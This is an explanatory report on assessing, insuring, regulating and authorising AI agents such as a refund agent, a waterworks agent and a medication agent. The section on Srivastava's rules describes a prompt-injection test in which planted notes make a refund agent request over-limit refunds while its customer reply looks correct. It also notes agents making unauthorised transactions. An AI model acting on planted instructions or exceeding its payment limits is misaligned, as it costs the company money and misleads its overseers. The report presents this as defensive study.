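Agents that score at least 28.5 points are in tier 1, which requires the strictest tests, and those that score below 15.2 are in tier 3. An agent that executes trades without review, with an impact (I) of 10, full autonomy (A = 5) and a tool score (T) of 13, scores 35.2 and is in tier 1. If the refund agent had an impact of 7, full autonomy and a tool score of 6, it would score 23.4 and be in tier 2. If a person approved every payment, A would fall to 1 and the score to 6.6, which would put the agent in tier 3.

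That drop shows a weakness of the method, because an agent with an impact of 9 whose every action needs approval can never score more than 13.4. It always ends up in the tier with the lightest tests, even if the approver approves actions without reading them. The formula also multiplies ordinal scores, so it has the problems that Cox identified in risk matrices. The cap on T does keep an agent with dozens of harmless tools out of the upper tiers. But near a boundary, the number of tools alone can still raise an agent's tier, although Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that it never can. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 moves from tier 3 to tier 2 once it has 13 read-only tools.

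The evidence is a simulation of 17 invented agents. When one agent failed its test, the method blocked the six that depended on its output and left the other ten running, as designed. The simulation does not show that high-scoring agents lose more money. A bank could use the scores to decide which agents to examine first, but not how much money to set aside for losses.

### Pricing risk from recorded runs

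Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, try to estimate losses in dollars, starting from a *trace*, the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls and messages. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, deleting or paying, and scores it for irreversibility, blast radius, uncertainty, its position in the task and how clearly the agent caused it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data adds nothing to the risk. Fixed rules then combine the trace with the customer's assets and the insurance terms to estimate a claim. The assets matter because the same deletion costs far more in a company's payment records than in a test environment.

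In a simulated portfolio, this method had an average pricing error of $569 per run, compared with $17,700 when every customer of a product paid the same price. The losses were simulated too, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method would predict real claims. Experts who audited 300 traces accepted the loss estimates for 295 of them, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but doesn't confirm the amounts.

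The team also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents. Intervening in runs that looked risky reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, although the team still used its own rules to calculate the losses. In a separate test on 5,000 traces, the risk score distinguished dangerous runs from others with an accuracy of 0.637, where guessing would score 0.5. A neural network scored only slightly higher, at 0.676, which suggests that danger is difficult to predict from a trace.

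No insurer has yet published a claims history for AI agents that could be used to test these prices. The researchers collected 31 public loss events, which are too few to estimate the probability of very large losses. These events also can't show how often agents cause losses, because nobody knows how many runs ended without one, and small losses rarely become public.

Xu and colleagues argue that such pricing can work only for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, because otherwise the agent's past runs are not comparable with its future ones. The refund agent might qualify, but a general assistant with access to a company's email, files and bank account would not.

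### What insurance covers

Most insurance policies don't mention AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that most of the risk is in "silent" cover, meaning an existing cyber, professional or general liability policy might pay because nothing in it excludes the loss. Insurers haven't charged for this risk, and some have begun to add exclusions. Policies that explicitly cover agents are still new and inconsistent. Many of the people who wrote the report work for insurers or brokers and would benefit from a larger market, but they have little reason to exaggerate the gaps in their own industry's policies.

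Xu and colleagues add that existing cyber and software insurance mainly covers data breaches, outages and errors in professional services. A policy might therefore pay if an intruder takes over the refund agent, but not if the agent misreads a complaint. The wholesaler also can't count on its model supplier to cover the loss, since providers often refuse liability for such losses. It should ask the insurer to confirm in writing which of its scenarios the policy covers, and not subtract any insurance payout from its estimate until the insurer answers.

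Even a policy that covers every kind of loss may leave most of a very large loss uninsured. Suppose the wholesaler pays the first $10,000 of each loss and the insurer pays up to $500,000 of the rest. With the invented distribution above, the insurer would pay about $12,500 of the $20,000 expected loss each year. But in a year with a $1.3 million loss, the wholesaler would have to pay about $800,000. Unlike a daily limit on refunds, which prevents part of a loss, insurance only transfers it to someone else.

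### Why many agents on one model don't diversify

Insurers normally limit their risk by covering many customers, who seldom all have losses in the same year. This works poorly if the customers' AI agents share a flaw. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers, and recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a provider's failure until they can model such losses. Companies would then be uninsured against a provider failure, the event most likely to hit their competitors at the same time.

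Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that a shared model creates a minimum tail loss that adding more agents doesn't reduce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every agent has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The table gives the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of years.

| Cause of the losses | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails independently | $44,000 | $13,000 |
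| One flaw makes all agents fail together | $1 million | $1 million |

The expected loss is $10,000 per agent in all four cases, so averages alone would not distinguish them. The second row assumes that the flaw affects every agent in the same year and costs each company the same amount. Companies actually use different prompts, tools and limits, and a payment cap at one company would still limit its loss. But even if a flaw that affects every agent occurs only once in 1,000 years, the average loss in the worst 1% of years can't fall below $100,000 per agent, however many agents the insurer covers.

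Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the insurer's side. If a shared failure happens with probability q, the variance of the average claim is at least q(1 − q) times the square of the difference between a claim in a year with a shared failure and a claim in a normal year. They suggest limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support for this part of the risk. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't remove this minimum and that companies need to depend less on any single model. Nobody has measured how often a flaw in one model causes losses at many companies at once.

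Agents can also cause correlated losses even if none of them is flawed. In June, US Congress members Foster and Sherman (2026) warned in *Request for Information re Agentic Trading* that trading agents with similar training data may react to the same signals in the same way and make markets more volatile. An agent that sells when prices fall might pass every test its owner ran, because selling is reasonable for one fund, but hundreds of funds doing so together can cause a crash.

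Part of that harm falls on other people. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and some investors got worse prices as a result. Knight's $460 million loss doesn't include those costs. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on preventing shared failures. It can at least estimate what it would lose if every agent it runs on one model failed on the same day.

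## When may the agent run on its own, and who decides?

Someone has to compare the estimated harm with what the law requires and with the harm they are willing to accept, then authorise the agent or refuse. The sector rules in the earlier sections settle part of this decision, and some laws and standards apply in every sector.

### The EU AI Act and US state laws

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems to manage risks throughout each system's life. The *provider* is the company that develops a system or puts its name on it. The provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and test the system against thresholds set in advance. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but Gasiola and colleagues note that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the European Commission's guidelines give a method for calculating it.

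Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, triaging emergency patients, and serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Medical devices are also high-risk if an outside body must assess them. Payments and trading are not on the list.

These duties were to apply to many systems from August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them. According to the industry federation Leaseurope, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products. The National Law Review puts credit assessment and critical infrastructure in the first group and medical devices in the second.

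| Agent | Is it high-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Waterworks agent that sets the chlorine dose | Probably | December 2027 |
| Medication agent | Probably, as a medical device | August 2028 |
| Refund agent | Probably not | – |
| Agent that scores loan applicants | Yes | December 2027 |

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also changes what counts as a safety component. AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or better performance, doesn't count, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. The waterworks agent should therefore count even if its supplier describes it as a tool for saving chemicals, because a wrong dose could poison people. An agent that only drafts maintenance reports probably wouldn't count.

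A waterworks that builds its own agent on a general-purpose model may become the provider, with all the duties of Article 9. The amended Act requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. The waterworks should reach this agreement before it buys the model, because it can't assess a system whose weaknesses the supplier keeps secret.

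Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, they must describe how, when and how often they will use the system, who it may affect, the specific risks of harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must also notify the authorities of the results and update the assessment when something changes.

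None of the three example agents would normally need this assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that score credit or price life and health insurance. The law firm Freshfields notes that the duty excludes safety components in infrastructure such as the water supply. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A bank whose agent scores loan applicants would have to do the assessment, but it could describe the risks without giving probabilities.

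US state laws cover other parts of the problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require a waterworks to assess its agent. A Texas law in force since the same month mainly prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI. Colorado's 2024 law originally required impact assessments, focused on discrimination, for AI used in decisions in areas such as healthcare and lending. Lawmakers postponed it in 2025 before it took effect, so companies there should check the current text rather than summaries of the original. Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets conditions for a single product.

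### What ISO/IEC 42005 asks for

An organisation can use an international standard to structure its assessment even where no law requires an assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It covers how to document the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data, models and setting, and the people it affects. The documentation also includes the system's likely benefits and harms, its failures and foreseeable misuse, and the measures against harm.

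The standard has a clause on establishing thresholds, but each organisation has to choose its own acceptable level of harm. The ISO/IEC final draft of January 2025 lists "risk appetite" among the internal factors that shape the process. Two waterworks could therefore follow the standard, document the same risk of poisoning and reach opposite decisions on whether the agent may run.

### What level of harm is acceptable?

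HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, treats the risk from an industrial activity as unacceptable in normal circumstances if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these levels, the risk is tolerable only if it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

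Suppose the waterworks supplies 50,000 people, and an overdose that reaches the town kills 1 in 1,000 of them. Both numbers are invented. The table combines them with the earlier estimates of how often an overdose would get past the barriers.

| Barriers | Overdoses reaching the town | Each resident's risk of death | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100 million a year | 0.0005 |
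| The alarm shares the agent's sensor | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year | 0.005 |
| The agent can also change the trip's setting | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.5 |

Even in the last row, each resident's risk is a tenth of the limit for the public, but the town could expect, once a century, an accident that kills 50 people. HSE has a separate guideline for such accidents: one that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The rate in the last row is 50 times that limit. An assessor who looked only at the risk to each person would miss this. Accidents on this scale are possible when an agent controls a shared supply, because a single error can harm everyone who uses it.

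The ALARP test can require further improvements even when the risk is below the limits for individuals and for large accidents. In Britain, the duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies even to low risks. Giving the alarm its own sensor would prevent an average of 0.0045 deaths a year. If a death counts as $10 million, as in the earlier example, that is worth $45,000 a year, so a $20,000 sensor would be easy to justify. The assessor should also consider not using the agent, or letting it control only the pumps. The waterworks saves money on chemicals while the residents bear the risk of poisoning, so a small saving would be a poor reason to accept even a low risk of death.

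For financial losses, a company can set its own *loss tolerance*. Suppose the wholesaler accepts an average loss of up to $30,000 a year from its refund agent, and a loss above $500,000 no more than once in 1,000 years. The agent's expected loss of $20,000 a year is within the first limit, but its 1-in-1,000-year loss of $1.3 million exceeds the second. A cap of $200,000 a day on total refunds would keep the loss within tolerance if staff always noticed a problem within two days, but not if they took three.

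This criterion works when the company pays for its own mistakes. It leaves out customers who were owed a refund and didn't get one, because the company gains from that error. It would also be wrong for a clinic to use its loss tolerance to decide how many patients the medication agent may injure, even if insurance covers the damages.

Another criterion is whether the agent does less harm than whoever did the work before. An agent can be safer on average but more dangerous for some people. In the earlier example, the medication agent caused 0.6 serious harms a year and the physicians 1.3. Suppose 0.5 of the agent's 0.6 harms fall on the tenth of patients who also attend a hospital elsewhere, because their records are often out of date. If the harms caused by physicians were spread evenly across patients, this group suffered 0.13 a year, so the agent would be almost four times as dangerous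 for them. The clinic could send these patients' requests to physicians and let the agent handle the rest.

A comparison can also make a bad agent look acceptable when the old system was worse. It can show that the agent would be an improvement, but not that the clinic has done what it reasonably could to prevent harm. Organisations should therefore use the comparison alongside a fixed limit and the ALARP test.

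### Turning evidence into a decision

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways often justify running a system with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with a claim, for example that a chlorine overdose will reach the town less than once in 10,000 years. The engineers divide this into smaller claims about how often the agent orders an overdose, how often each barrier fails, and whether the barriers fail independently, and each of these needs evidence. A reviewer can then see, for example, that the argument relies on a trip nobody has tested for three years.

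The people who write a safety case may look only for evidence that supports what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. A safety case for an agent therefore needs a reviewer who tries to prove it wrong.

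In R-BED, Srivastava proposes fixed rules for this step. Each claim about the system gets one of four statuses. A claim is *supported* if adequate evidence backs it for a stated configuration, population and period, *refuted* if the evidence shows a violation, *unresolved* if the evidence is inadequate, and *not applicable* if someone has documented why it doesn't matter.

The record also shows how independent the evidence is. At level I0, it comes from the team that builds or runs the system. At I1, it comes from another team under the same management, and at I2 from a separate part of the organisation with its own reporting line. At I3, it comes from an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. The decision is one of the following:

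| Decision | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The system runs within stated limits until its authorisation expires |
| Restrict | The system runs only under narrower conditions while evidence is incomplete |
| Escalate | Someone with more authority decides, and the system does nothing new in the meantime |
| Remediate | The team fixes a fault and has the system retested before its use expands |
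| Stop | The organisation withdraws the system or one of its functions |

The most important rule is that the organisation can't treat an unresolved claim as evidence that the agent is safe. If the claim concerns severe or irreversible harm, the organisation can't choose "deploy", and it can choose "restrict" only if a tested barrier outside the model prevents that harm. Limiting the agent to 5% of cases isn't enough, because the customers or patients in those cases would face the same danger.

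This rule can cause harm by delaying a safer agent. If the medication agent would prevent 0.7 serious harms a year compared with the physicians, each year spent collecting evidence means more injured patients. But that benefit is an estimate, and the missing evidence might show that it is wrong. A restricted trial behind tested barriers can reduce both the delay and the danger.

### A refund agent that appeared to work

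Srivastava demonstrates the rules on an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds. The agent reads a document containing a planted note, which makes it request a refund above its limit. Its reply to the customer still looks correct, so an evaluation that scored only the reply could count the task as a success without checking whether anything had stopped the refund.

The invented tests examine the payment too. Planted notes cause an over-limit request in 3 of 20 scenarios, which refutes the claim that they can't override the refund policy. Testers then force 25 over-limit requests, and none ends in a payment. That sounds reassuring, but the true failure rate could still be 13.7%, above the 10% limit set before the test. The claim that the barrier works is therefore unresolved. (Srivastava uses a slightly stricter calculation than the one in the earlier section on testing.)

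The team adds a separate authorisation service that checks every refund on the server. An independent reviewer inside the organisation forces 60 more requests, and again none gets through. The upper bound falls to 6.0%, so the claim is now supported. Planted notes can still make the agent ask for too much money, but the new service stops the payment.

The rules still forbid full deployment, because nobody has evidence from real operation that the system never completes an unauthorised refund. The decision is to restrict the agent to 5% of customer requests for 30 days. This trial can supply some of the missing evidence, but no number of days without an unauthorised refund can prove that one will never happen, so whoever approves wider use will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

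The example shows how to apply the rules, not whether they lead to better decisions. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that the rules block decisions experts consider unjustified without blocking many they consider justified. Nobody has tested any of them. He also warns that an unsafe system can satisfy all the rules if its tests were poor.

### Widening the agent's authority in stages

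The phased approach that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend includes reducing an agent's access and autonomy again after failures, but they don't specify the stages. A plan for the waterworks agent might look like this, with invented details:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to begin | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend pump speeds during the day | Simulator tests, including faulty sensors | A recommendation would have cut off the supply |
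| 2 | Set pump speeds after approval, during the day | 299 recommendations in a row that an engineer judged safe | Operators approve an error inserted as a test |
| 3 | Set pump speeds alone within a narrow range, during the day | Tests in which the controller rejected every command outside the range | The agent causes abnormal water pressure |
| 4 | Do the same at night | A drill in which the night operator took over in time | The night operator misses an alarm |
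| 5 | Also set the chlorine dose after approval | A hazard analysis for chlorine, and tests of the trip and the mechanical stop | The trip has to block a dose |
| 6 | Set the dose alone, between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre | A year at stage 5, including a winter and a storm, and an independent check of the barriers | The trip has to block a dose, or a barrier fails a test |

After stage 1, each step widens only one or two of four things: the agent's actions, limits, hours and autonomy. If the waterworks widened all four at once and errors increased, the staff wouldn't know which change caused them. Good results with pumps are little evidence that the agent can handle chlorine safely, so stage 5 needs a new hazard analysis. Utah's plan for Doctronic has no pass marks, so the agent could move to the next phase because enough patients had used it, even if the results were mediocre.

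The organisation should decide in advance what will trigger a stop, a repair or a referral to a higher authority, when nobody has to defend a project that is already running. Srivastava suggests stopping the system for review after any completed harm that is severe or irreversible. If a barrier fails a retest, the decision goes to someone with more authority, and if it was the only barrier, the system stops. Repeated near misses require a repair. Unread warnings don't count as real monitoring, so if reviewers have more warnings than they can handle, that also goes to a higher authority.

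Even a good agent will sometimes set off a trigger. If 1 command in 1,000 is unsafe and the agent gives 20 a day, a rule that sends it back a stage after every unsafe command will do so about once every 50 days. The waterworks should plan for this by keeping enough trained operators to do the work by hand. Otherwise, managers will be tempted to ignore the trigger because they have nobody to replace the agent.

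### When evidence expires

Repeating every test after every change to the agent would be impractical, so Srivastava proposes recording which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. The effect of a change then depends on its size:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Very small change (patch) | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Evidence is void |
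| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In the refund example, a major model change voids the evidence on over-limit refunds, so that claim becomes unresolved again. Someone has to review the monitoring drill and repeat the test of whether customers can see each other's accounts. The test of how fast the alarm reacts stays valid because it doesn't depend on the model.

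The first of these results is debatable. The testers forced the over-limit requests themselves, and the server would reject them whichever model sent them. A more capable model might find a way around the server, which would justify a new attack test, but the old result would still hold for the requests the testers sent.

The table may also be too lenient with small prompt changes. In the office tests described earlier, adding a policy on when to ask for confirmation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions to about a fifth. It is therefore safer to judge a prompt change by a quick test than by its length. Many small changes can also add up to a large one, and Srivastava acknowledges that his rules don't account for this.

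For the refund agent, a reasonable set of rules would be:

| Change | Evidence to replace | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Error rate, attack tests, and tests of how well people catch the agent's errors | Tests of payment limits enforced on the server |
| New prompt | Error rate and attack tests for the tasks it affects | Tests of barriers outside the model |
| New tool | Action inventory, hazard analysis and worst-case loss | Tests of barriers on other tools, if the new one can't bypass them |
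| Higher payment limit | Expected loss, worst-case loss, and the test of the limit itself | Error rate on ordinary complaints, though fraudsters may try harder |

If the medication agent's supplier replaced the model every two months, each model would be gone before the clinic had finished its 75 working days of shadow operation. The clinic could make the supplier keep one version available for a year, or return the agent to physician approval after each update. If neither is possible, the clinic can't rely on a measured error rate and has to limit the agent to renewals where its barriers would prevent serious harm.

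Evidence should also expire after a set period, even if nobody has noticed a change, because patients, fraudsters and staff change over time. Srivastava suggests authorising the systems that need the closest monitoring for at most 90 days, though he chose that number as an illustration. The ISO/IEC 42005 draft recommends considering a reassessment when the users, data, performance or surroundings change, and completing it before making the change that prompted it.

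### Who should assess the agent?

The developer knows the model best. It can test the model without its safeguards, see failures across many customers and correct them in the next version. But it may know nothing about a particular town's pipes or a clinic's late records. It also wants to sell the product, which gives it a reason for the "risk hacking" described earlier. The AI Act lets providers decide for themselves in some cases that a listed use poses no significant risk, though they must document that decision and register the system.

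The operator, such as the clinic or waterworks, knows the permissions, staff and equipment that determine how far harm can spread. Only the operator can assess the system as it will run. But the operator often gains from using the agent, may not understand the model, and sees only its own incidents. A clinic with four physicians is unlikely to have an independent department to check its assessment.

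An outside assessor can bring experience from many organisations and has less reason to defend the project. Outside assessment works only if the assessor gets enough access and can deliver bad news without losing the client. An assessor who depends on repeat business from the developer wouldn't meet Srivastava's highest level of independence. Outside assessment also takes time and money, which is one reason not to require it everywhere. The amended AI Act doesn't require manufacturers to use an outside body merely because a product contains high-risk AI. Where product law allows it, they may assess the product themselves if they follow recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

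A regulator can demand evidence, compare companies and stop a dangerous system. It also has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, since residents can't easily choose another water supply, for example. But regulators may lack the staff to examine every agent, let alone every change to an agent's prompt. The European Union postponed its rules partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. A regulator's approval can also make an operator less careful, even though the approval may cover a configuration the operator no longer uses.

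The developer could supply evidence about the model, and the operator could estimate the harm from the whole configured system. For the refund agent, an internal reviewer outside the project would usually be enough, because the company bears most of the losses. For the waterworks and medication agents, an outside assessor should check the critical barriers, and a regulator should set the limit on harm to the public. Srivastava also proposes that someone other than the evaluator and the business owner authorise any system that could cause severe or irreversible harm. At the waterworks, the manager whose budget benefits from using less chlorine should therefore not authorise the agent to set the dose on its own.
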